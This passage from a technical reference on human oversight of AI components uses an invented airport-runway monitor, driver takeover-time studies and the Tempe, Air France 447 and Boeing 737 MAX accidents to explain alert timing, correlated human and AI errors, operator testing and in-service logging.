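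The procedure also does not help find errors that the operator and the component share. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes research in which an AI recommendation matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate and reinforced it, an effect called false confirmation. An operator who mistakes the tyre for a shadow and then sees "clear" will be more confident than before. The procedure works best when the operator and the component are likely to make different mistakes.

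Asking the operator for a first judgement before showing the component's report adds work, since the operator would have to study every picture. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for one only where the monitor is weak, such as on the 1,000 wet-asphalt pictures, and to show the report straight away in other conditions.

### A second person or tool

A cross-check is most valuable when the second checker makes different mistakes from the first. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the errors of people and AI models had a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.60 for the errors of the two AI models. Always choosing the correct answer when two checkers disagreed would have given an accuracy of 78–79% for the people paired with a model, but only 75% for the two models. The people were paid online raters who voted in groups of three, so the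 figures may not carry over to trained operators. Still, they suggest that a colleague who looks at the picture may add more than another model that learned from similar data.

When the human and the AI disagree, it is not always clear which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between the two answers. Averaged over 260 set-ups, even the best rules did slightly worse than simply using the better of the two. The runway example needs no such rule because it has a safe default. If either checker reports debris, the runway stays closed, which causes some additional needless closures.

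The second person should give an opinion before hearing the first person's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A colleague who wrongly says "looks clear to me" could therefore mislead the operator much as the component does.

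A second tool is useful when it has information that the first lacks. In the second X-ray session, the specialised agents caught 43 of the lead agent's 73 errors, many of which were statements about the specialised agents' own programs. At the runway, a debris radar has this advantage over a second model that receives the same camera picture.

### Why one cannot simply multiply the miss rates

When a second checker is added, the share of hazards that both checkers miss is the product of their miss rates only if they detect hazards independently. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this calculation for laboratory hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, the two together miss 20% × 30%, or 6%. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, for example when people defer uncritically to wrong AI output, but expects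 the errors of an AI that only advises or audits to remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention.

For the runway, suppose a test without a monitor shows that the operator finds half of all errors. The strict monitor misses 21%. Multiplying the two miss rates (0.21 × 0.5) gives an estimate that both miss 10.5% of errors, or about 1 a month.

The same pictures are likely to be hard for both, however. If *m* is the monitor's miss rate, *h* the operator's miss rate and *φ* the correlation between their misses, the share of errors that both miss is

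*mh* + *φ* √[*m*(1 − *m*)*h*(1 − *h*)].

With no correlation, the second term disappears. With the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found between people and AI models, the result is about 19%, or 1.9 errors a month. The operator still finds half of all errors when working alone, but the monitor catches nearly all of those anyway. The real correlation between a runway monitor and its operator could be quite different, and it should be lower if the monitor uses radar than if it uses the camera picture.

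A second reason why the rates depend on each other is that people check for errors differently when they have help. Without assistance, the raters in the study by Shi and colleagues correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. With candidate answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%. With a different kind of help from Gemini, the figure for Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5% with the two kinds of help, because the raters did better on the questions that the models got right. These comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the falls, but we would expect this pattern if people were relying on it.

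If the runway operator's detection rate fell in the same proportion as for Sonnet, from 50% to about 28%, the number of errors that both the operator and the monitor miss each month would rise from about 1 to 1.5. This would happen even if the errors the monitor misses were no harder than others for the operator to detect. The operator may also fail to take in a tenth of the monitor's alerts, which would add another 0.8 errors a month.

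Designers therefore need to know what share of the monitor's missed errors operators find while the monitor is running. That share can change whenever the monitor changes. Suppose the airport moves from the strict threshold to the middle one, which reduces the monitor's missed errors from 2.1 a month to 1.0. If operators found half of the missed errors before the change but now trust the better monitor enough to stop looking, about 1 error a month goes undiscovered, as before, and the airport has 27 more false alerts.

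## Leaving enough time to act on an alert

Catching an error does not help if the operator learns of it too late to act, such as when an alert that the runway may not be clear sounds as the aircraft touches down. A designer therefore has to work out how much time is available and how much of it each step will take.

### The time budget

The time budget runs from the moment an error occurs to the last moment at which somebody can still prevent the harm. Five steps have to fit into it:

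time available > detect + notice + understand + decide + act.

Suppose the invented runway system wrongly reports "clear" while an aircraft is approaching, and the pilot has 60 seconds left to abandon the landing. The time budget ends after those 60 seconds, before touchdown. The table gives an invented duration for each step.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The monitor compares the cameras' report with the radar. | 5 |
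| Notice | The operator hears the alert and turns to the screen. | 5 |
| Understand | The operator reads the alert and looks at the picture. | 20 |
| Decide | The operator settles on stopping the landing. | 10 |
| Act | The operator closes the runway, and the controller tells the pilot to go around. | 10 |
| Total | | 50 |

This leaves 10 seconds to spare. The supplier might offer a monitor that waits 15 seconds longer to confirm an error. The pilot would get fewer false alerts, because a radar return from a passing bird will usually have gone by then. But detection would take 20 seconds, bringing the total to 65, so the pilot would get the alert 5 seconds too late.

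The same wait would be harmless if the next aircraft were three minutes away. The designer could therefore have the monitor wait only when traffic allows, or have it raise a caution after 5 seconds and confirm or cancel the caution after 20.

The 50 seconds is also only an average. If the total time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the operator will be too late about one time in six, or about seven times in ten with the slower monitor. For the operator to be in time in 19 of 20 cases, the average total must be no more than about 43.5 seconds. Even that may be optimistic, because response times usually have a long tail on the slow side.

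In aviation, assumptions like these can affect how a manufacturer classifies a hazard. According to EASA, quoted by FlightGlobal, a manufacturer may rely on the crew's actions to make a failure less severe, and whether those actions work "directly affects the classification". The manufacturer has to predict how pilots will recognise, interpret and respond to the failure. The accuracy of these predictions became a critical issue for the Boeing 737 MAX.

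### How long drivers take to respond

The most thorough measurements come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. In each study, a car drove itself until it asked the driver to take over or an event on the road made that necessary. The takeover time ran from that moment until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

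The mean across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes variation between condition averages, so it does not show how much individual drivers vary.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate the causes of these differences. In its baseline case, a highly automated car makes an urgent request, with a sound, to a driver who is looking at something other than the road but has nothing in their hands. Each other row changes one condition.

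| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| The request also includes vibration. | 1.80 s |
| The driver is not doing a visual task. | 1.95 s |
| The driver has to take other traffic into account. | 2.58 s |
| The request has no sound. | 2.66 s |
| The driver is holding a device. | 2.71 s |
| The situation is not urgent. | 3.43 s |

Urgency has the largest effect on how quickly drivers take over. Drivers take longer when they have more time, perhaps because they check the mirrors or adjust their seat. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took over after an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds available, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the experiment gave the driver little time.

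For the same reason, a designer cannot subtract 2.72 seconds from the time available and call the rest a safety margin. Accidents happen to the slowest drivers, and the averages leave out anyone who did not respond at all. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds between drivers. If those times followed a bell curve, one driver in 20 would have needed more than 35 seconds. Across the studies, takeover times also tended to vary more in conditions where the average was longer.

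Drivers also responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. A driver who has had no takeover request for six months may well be slower than most of these participants. Only five studies used a real car, and Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot show how much time is safe.

### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

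Many of these studies stopped timing once the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, so a driver who grabs the wheel without knowing why counts as fast.

Zhang and colleagues divide the driver's response into several stages: perceiving the request, working out what it means, choosing a response, moving hands and feet into position, and acting. Researchers can time some of these separately, for example by recording when the driver's eyes return to the road and when the hands reach the wheel. None of these times shows when the driver understood the situation. In several experiments, drivers who had little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering.

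Alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues point out that these alerts could still help drivers do the right thing once they have control. A supplier who reports only takeover times would miss such a benefit.

Earlier reviews that considered the quality of the takeover as well as its speed arrived at longer times. Radlmayr and Bengler judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds seemed adequate, depending on the driver's state and the circumstances.

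At the runway, pressing a button might take one second. The operator spends most of the 50 seconds finding out what is wrong and what to do about it, so the driving studies are little help in estimating how long the operator will need. The airport has to measure that itself, and should record both how quickly the operator closed a runway and whether it was the correct one.

### When the driver does not respond

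UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. When the system can no longer continue, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. The car has to keep driving itself in the meantime.

| Time since the request began | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | It shows a visual signal, together with a sound or a vibration. |
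| 4 seconds at the latest | It makes the request more insistent and adds vibration if there was none. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second. |
| Afterwards | It brings the car to a standstill unless the driver takes over. |

After a severe failure, the system may begin the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

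When the system can predict that it will have to stop driving, for instance because the motorway is about to end, it must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before that point. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs about 160 more to stop at the permitted rate, so the request has to come more than half a kilometre ahead. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough. The first version of the regulation limited the systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

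Ten seconds is more than three times the average response time in the meta-analysis. Some drivers will still be too slow, but the design allows for this by stopping the car if nobody takes over. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, which is one reason it is better for the driver to take over.

The system also has to monitor the driver during normal operation. It checks that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and looks for signs that the driver is available, such as eye or head movements. If it detects none, it warns the driver and then issues a transition demand. This uses part of the time budget before any emergency, when there is time to spare.

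The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has also drafted rules that cover automated driving systems beyond lane keeping. These rules put more weight on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe in its intended conditions. A manufacturer should check which rules apply to its vehicle and in which version, because one regulation may set a fixed number of seconds where another does not.

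### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

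The NTSB reconstructed what the system registered. Lidar, which appears in the table, measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What the system registered and did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman. The system classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path. |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object. The system assumes that it is not moving. |
| 4.2 | It classifies her as a vehicle again. |
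| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible. It recognises an emergency, holds back the brakes and gives no alert. |
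| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel. |

The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

No sensor or system reported a failure during the trip, so this was an error in the sense used in this reference. The system had no provision for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road.

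The delay between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact was deliberate, and Uber called it "action suppression". In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took control. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. This is the same decision as making the runway monitor wait 15 seconds to be sure, but the system in Tempe had only 1.2 seconds left and used 1 of them to wait.

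After the one-second delay, the system braked hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because the systems' radars used the same frequencies.

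Uber relied on the operator to fill this gap. It instructed her to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and intervene to prevent a collision. But she was looking down from about 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before it. According to phone records, a television programme was streaming on her phone. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she kept the phone.

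### What the operator could still have done

By a rough calculation, a driver who braked fully the instant the alert sounded would have slowed the car by only about 4 mph before it reached the woman. The car was less than 4 metres from her at that point. The police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so it needed about 22 metres to stop from 45 mph.

An alert at 1.2 seconds would hardly have been better for the operator. The car was then about 22 metres away, so she would have had to brake fully with almost no delay. A machine could have come much closer to doing that if its designers had allowed it to brake that hard.

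For a driver who responds after the meta-analysis average of 2.7 seconds, the alert would have had to sound about 4 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, this operator had taken control 3 seconds after the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging. But at 4 seconds before impact, the system still classified the woman as a vehicle outside the car's path, so it had no collision to warn about.

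The changing classifications were another sign that something was wrong. The system classified the object as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a vehicle again, a pattern well suited to the consistency checks described earlier. If a monitor had raised an alert when the classification began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, the operator would have had about 2.5 seconds to start braking. That might have been enough, but such changes may be common on a busy street, so the monitor could have produced many false alerts. The system could also have slowed the car slightly whenever it could not confidently identify what was ahead, which would have given everyone more time.

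An attentive operator might not have needed an alert. The woman becomes visible on the car's video about 2 seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see considerably farther than the video shows.

Uber later removed action suppression, allowed harder braking to reduce the force of a crash, kept the position records of reclassified objects and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. According to Uber, the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the software also contained other changes. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

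### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The crew noticed the first alert immediately and had several minutes before impact, but they never worked out what was happening.

Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected that the probes' readings disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

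The crew heard a sound indicating that the autopilot was off. The central display showed messages about the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the lost protections, followed by others about systems that depended on airspeed. Most of these messages reported effects of a single problem, which was that the speed readings disagreed and the crew should not rely on them. No message at that point identified this problem. The French investigators later listed the lack of a clear display of the disagreement among the factors in the accident.

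The pilots noticed that they had lost the speed readings. The procedure for this situation was essentially to hold a known pitch and thrust, but the display did not lead them to it and they did not call for it. The pilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.

About 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning started and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning returned. The crew could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse.

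The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The accident was easiest to prevent in the first 46 seconds, before the continuous stall warning, when the crew only had to keep the aircraft flying roughly as it was.

A single message such as "AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE. HOLD PITCH AND THRUST" would have shortened the step that took too long. No one can say whether it would have saved the flight, because the crew also failed to act on a loud, correct stall warning. EASA expects a similar difficulty with AI and warns that people may lack the training to recognise and respond to cascading failures.

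Under the lane keeping regulation, a car keeps driving for at least ten seconds in most cases while it waits for the driver to take over. The A330's autopilot instead stopped at once because it no longer had a reliable speed reading. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude while diagnosing the fault.

### When the system should act first

Asking the operator makes sense only if the operator can answer in time. If there isn't enough time, either the system acts by itself or nothing is done.

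The harm a needless action could do also matters. Uber had some reason to fear sudden braking, since other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, though the NTSB does not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking. Automatic actions are easiest to justify when they are mild and reversible, such as slowing down or holding the next aircraft.

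For the runway, the response could depend on how long the pilot can still abandon the landing.

| Time left | What the system does when the monitor doubts a "clear" report |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | It replaces "clear" with "unknown" and alerts the operator, who sends a driver. |
| 60 seconds | It does the same, proposes closing the runway and waits for the operator to confirm. |
| 20 seconds | It closes the runway, notifies the controller and then tells the operator. |

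Suppose 1 alert in 20 comes when only 20 seconds are left. The loose threshold produces 100 false alerts a month, so the system would needlessly send about 5 aircraft around each month. The strict threshold produces 8, so this would happen about once every two and a half months. Going around is a routine manoeuvre, but it adds work for pilots and controllers and has its own risks. A designer could therefore use the loose threshold to alert the operator and the strict one to close the runway automatically.

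Automatic closure also moves the example from EASA's level 1A to level 2A, which has more demanding objectives, and creates another way to mislead the operator, as the autothrottle did on the flight to Amsterdam. A system that acts first should immediately report what it did, the evidence it acted on, and how to reverse the action: "RUNWAY CLOSED AUTOMATICALLY. Radar detects an object at the north end. Aircraft sent around. Reopen after inspection."

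### Proposing a solution: HF-32 and HF-33

Under two of EASA's objectives on failures, the system does more than alert the user but does not act on its own. It should propose a solution (HF-32) and can carry it out once the user confirms (HF-33).

EASA sets no such requirement for errors, but the same approach can save time. In the runway example, the operator needed 10 seconds to decide and 10 to act. If the alert came with a button labelled "Close runway and notify tower", the decision might take 5 seconds and the action 8, since the controller still has to speak to the pilot. The total would fall from 50 seconds to 43, just within the 43.5-second limit for succeeding in 19 of 20 cases.

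The proposed action has to be safe even if the monitor is mistaken. Closing the runway is one such action. A proposal to continue the landing would rely on the AI component's answer, which is in doubt. Conventional software should therefore choose the proposal from a short list, without using that answer.

A single large button also makes it easier for the operator to confirm by habit. This hardly matters for closing the runway, because a careless "yes" wastes a few minutes.

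The confirmation step can itself be a problem in some cases, because HF-33 does not specify what happens if the user fails to answer, and an operator may be on the telephone or away from the desk. EASA separately suggests mitigating safety risk by having a backup take over from the AI-based system, and does not mention a confirmation there. A designer can combine the two by giving the proposal a time limit, much as the lane keeping regulation does. Closing the runway and reaching the pilot takes up to 10 seconds, so the system has to start no later than 50 seconds after the wrong "clear". If the operator has neither confirmed nor rejected the proposal after 45 seconds, the system should close the runway itself.

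## Testing whether operators notice, and checking in service

The 45-second limit works only if operators usually answer an alert within that time. This is a guess until somebody measures it, and so are the 5 seconds to notice an alert and the 20 to understand it. A simulator test can provide the measurements, and service records can show whether they still hold a year later.

### A simulator test from start to finish

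The test team picks the most harmful errors from the table that the designer drew up before building the monitor. In the hypothetical runway system, the error is reporting "clear" when a strip of tyre lies on wet asphalt. The team prepares two versions of this scenario. In one, the radar detects the tyre and the monitor raises an alert. In the other, the radar misses it too and the monitor stays silent.

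Tests work best when the team inserts the error at the input, feeding the system an edited camera picture and matching radar data for the real software to process. Putting a finished alert on the screen tests the operator, but not the monitor or the delay before the alert appears.

Each operator then works what looks like an ordinary two-hour shift, with normal traffic, radio calls and routine alarms from other equipment. Operators know they are taking part in a study and that something unusual may happen, but not what or when. In a small control room they will soon tell each other what happened, so the team should run all the sessions within a few days or vary the pictures.

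| Measure | How to record it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share who notice | Count operators who stop the next aircraft because of the error. | Asking afterwards "Did you notice?", since some people will say yes either way |
| Delay | Time from the wrong "clear" to the operator's first action | Leaving out those who never noticed, which makes the average look better |
| Correctness | Whether the operator closed the right runway and sent the driver to the right spot | Counting any quick response as a success |
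| Reaction to false alerts | Whether the operator follows the procedure, and how quickly he or she responds to the next true alert | Testing people who have never had a false alert from this system |

The last of these is difficult to test in a two-hour session. Even the loose threshold produces fewer than 4 alerts a day, so a realistic session would contain none or one. The airport could instead trial the monitor alongside its existing inspections for some weeks, and bring the operators to the simulator once they are used to its false alerts.

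To find out what the alert contributes, the team needs a comparison. Suppose it divides 90 operators into three groups of 30 and gets these results (the numbers are invented).

| Group | Operators who noticed the tyre in time |
|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert. | 27 of 30 |
| The monitor is running but stays silent. | 6 of 30 |
| There is no monitor. | 12 of 30 |

The alert raises the share from 40% to 90%. But operators with a silent monitor found only half as many errors as operators with no monitor, perhaps because they relied on it. (With groups of 30, a difference between 6 and 12 could also be chance.) If the monitor detects 79% of the month's 10 errors, operators never learn of

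10 × [0.79 × 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.8] ≈ 2.5 errors a month.

A team that skipped the middle group and used the 40% from operators without a monitor would have calculated 2.1.

### Why repeated errors inflate the result

Giving each operator ten errors in one session saves expensive simulator time, but after the first error, operators know what the test is about and start looking for more. Suppose 40% of operators notice the first error and 80% notice each later one. The average over ten errors is 76%, but 40% is the better guide to service, where an operator may see no error for weeks.

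Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave each participant only one automation failure to find. One group flew a simulation in which they had to keep a target on track, manage fuel and monitor the engine status at the same time. A second group only monitored the engine status, and a third did a simple visual watching task.

People who had all three tasks were worse at finding the single automation failure than at finding engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines by hand. More of them found the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes of the 30-minute session than in the last 10. The same was true of people doing the simple watching task. People who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

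The runway test should therefore give operators their normal workload, because someone who is only watching the screen will probably do better than someone who is also handling traffic. The error should also come late in the session, because operators are still fresh after five minutes.

An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh supports the same conclusion. Participants detected substantially fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, a difference that appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. The runway component, which is right 999 times in 1,000 month after month, is much closer to the constant condition.

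Neither result measures how much repetition inflates a score, since that would require comparing one error with many directly. The case for testing with a single error rests partly on common sense about what people expect, and partly on findings such as drivers taking over about a second faster the second time. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested detection of a single failure over three sessions, which gives people longer to get used to a system before it goes wrong. An airport that can bring its operators back three times could use the same design.

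The team can still use all ten errors. It can use each operator's first error to calculate the share of operators who notice, and the later ones to compare wordings or to see whether operators follow the procedure.

### How many operators the test needs

If all 30 operators notice the error, the true rate may still be well below 100%. Let *L* be the lowest true rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result. If each of *n* operators notices with probability *L*, the chance that all of them do is *L*ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% lower bound,

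*L* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 operators *L* is about 0.905, so the test supports a claim of at most 90%. If 3 of the 30 miss the error, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as about 24%. At that rate, a group of 30 would have three or fewer misses only 5% of the time.

A team needs a very large test to support a claim that operators notice a high proportion of errors. The table shows how many operators the team must test, each facing one error, to support each claim with 95% confidence.

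| Claim: at least this share notice | Operators needed if none misses | Operators needed if one misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Showing that a design meets the earlier target of 19 in 20 therefore requires testing 59 operators, all of whom must notice. A good design can easily fail this test. If 98% of operators would notice, the chance that all 59 do is only about 30%.

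The team has to choose the number of operators and the number of misses allowed before the test starts. If it plans for 59 operators, sees one miss and then keeps adding operators until the test passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Giving 30 operators ten errors each does not produce 300 independent trials. If each person either always understands the alert or never does, the nine further errors per person add no information, and the lower bound stays at 90%.

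A single airport may employ only a dozen people who do this job. If all 12 notice, the lower bound is 78%. The supplier could recruit operators from several airports, provided they have similar training and use the same displays.

### What an assessor can accept

Few projects will test 299 operators, so an assessor will rarely see proof that 99% of operators notice an alert. The assessor can more realistically ask for a design that is safe even if a smaller share of operators notice.

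For errors that the monitor detects, the automatic closure after 45 seconds means that the runway will usually close even if one operator in ten misses the alert. A test with 30 operators and no misses may then be enough, as long as the airport also shows that the automatic closure works.

There is no such fallback for errors the monitor misses. In the invented test, 6 of 30 operators found the tyre without an alert, and the true share could be as low as 9%. An assessor should assume a share near 9% rather than the observed 20%. If the resulting risk is too high, the system needs a better monitor or more frequent inspections, because testing another 30 operators would only make the estimate more precise.

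The reasons for the misses matter as much as their number. If three operators missed the alert because a radio call drowned out the tone, the designer can change the sound and repeat the test with new operators. The three misses should stay in the results even after this change, because the new sound may have its own problems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what a test can leave out. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. MCAS, a conventional software function on the aircraft, moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and in both accidents the left sensor's reading was far too high.

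Boeing intended every MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the two sensors. According to a Boeing statement published by ASDNews (2019), the software activated this alert only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. The alert did not work on 80% of the aircraft, according to HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max*. Boeing's engineers discovered the fault in 2017, but the company took no further action because it judged that safety was not at risk. AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) reports that Boeing told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

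It is uncertain how much the alert would have helped. Boeing argued in *737 MAX Updates* (2019) that pilots' actions, checklists and training depend on other, primary indicators. The crews already had several alerts, and one more could have added to the confusion. But this alert would have identified the disagreement that caused the others, and Indonesian investigators cited its absence as a factor in the Lion Air crash.

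*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, an NTSB recommendation report of September 2019, describes how Boeing tested pilots' responses to MCAS. The simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the faulty sensor that could cause it.

| | Boeing's simulator tests | The flights |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The test team commanded the stabiliser to move as MCAS would move it. | A false sensor reading activated MCAS. |
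| What the pilots saw and felt | The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose went down. | The same, together with a vibrating control column that warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed |
| Response | Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. | Three crews responded in three different ways, and none matched the assumption. |

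The third crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the accident, with the same sensor fault. They eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements before they lost control.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond in time. It already had evidence that a pilot might be slower. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the outcome catastrophic. Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee as saying that federal guidelines assume four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the simulator result.

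A better test would have fed a false angle of attack into the simulator, so that every alert caused by the bad reading appeared at once. It would have used ordinary airline pilots who did not know what failure to expect. MCAS would have activated again five seconds after the pilot corrected it, as it did in service, and the results would have included the slowest response times as well as the average.

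The runway equivalent is a rainstorm that, within a minute, makes the cameras unreliable, sets off the weather alarm and trips a lighting circuit. An operator who handles the camera alert well when it comes alone may attend to the lights first.

None of this would have revealed the missing alert if Boeing's simulator had included the optional indicator. Finding that fault requires checking each configuration customers can buy. An airport can check its own system by placing an object on a closed runway, arranging for the cameras and the radar to disagree, and confirming that the alert appears at the operator's desk. The check takes a few minutes, and the airport should repeat it after every software update.

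The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider all possible alerts when they make assumptions about how pilots will respond, and that it develop methods for validating those assumptions. The NTSB also asked for design standards for tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first. In May 2025, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues reported in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that manufacturers still had no well-established common document on how to validate assumed crew responses. A committee of the standards body SAE had begun to draft reports on part of the problem. Until such a document exists, an assessor has to judge each test on its merits.

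### What to log in service

A simulator test covers the operators, software and runway as they were in the month of the test. To find out what happens later, the airport needs a log with three kinds of entry.

The log has to record each alert, with the component's answer, the monitor's score, the threshold, the software version and the time left before the next movement. It also has to record when the operator silenced the sound, opened the picture and closed the runway, and what the driver found. Errors that people discovered without an alert, through routine inspections, pilots' radio calls and damage reports, have to be included too, and somebody has to match each of them with what the component reported at the time.

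Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems*, propose tracking how often people override an AI system, how often their decisions conflict with its decisions, and anomalies in the confidence it displays. They base this on a review of literature and regulations, so they have no data on how well these indicators predict trouble. Each indicator is also ambiguous. For example, if overrides become rarer, the component may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking it.

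For the runway, these patterns would justify a closer look.

| Pattern in the log | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators silence alerts within a second and do nothing else. | They dismiss alerts by habit. | The share of recent alerts that were false, and a few shifts in person |
| Drivers find more debris without an alert than before. | The monitor has become worse, perhaps since the airport resurfaced the runway. | The monitor's results on recent pictures with known answers |
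| Nobody has recorded a missed error for a year. | Nobody is looking for them. | Whether inspectors' findings reach the log |
| Alerts double after an update. | The update changed the scores, so the old threshold no longer fits. | The hit rate and false-alert rate at the new threshold |
| One shift responds much more slowly than the others. | Training or staffing differs. | What else those operators have to do at the time |

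The one-second limit is a rule of thumb. Nobody can read the alert and study a picture in that time, but an operator may sensibly silence the sound before dealing with the problem, so the log should also show what happened in the next minute. If managers use the figures to discipline people, operators will soon learn to wait two seconds before pressing the button.

A large drop in the share of alerts that operators take in shows up fairly quickly. The strict monitor raises about 24 true alerts in three months. Operators who take in 90% of them miss 2 or 3, but if the share falls to 60%, they miss 9 or 10, which a manager would notice.

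Errors that raise no alert are much harder to find. Suppose a reviewer studies 200 pictures a month, chosen at random from those that raised no alert. With 2.1 missed errors among nearly 10,000 checks without an alert, the reviewer would find one about every two years. If the 200 were chosen only from wet-asphalt pictures, which accounted for 1.4 of the 2.1 missed errors in the earlier example, the reviewer would find one every three or four months. The airport can also place a known number of test objects on the runway during planned closures and count how many the system reports.

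### The HAIKU requirements

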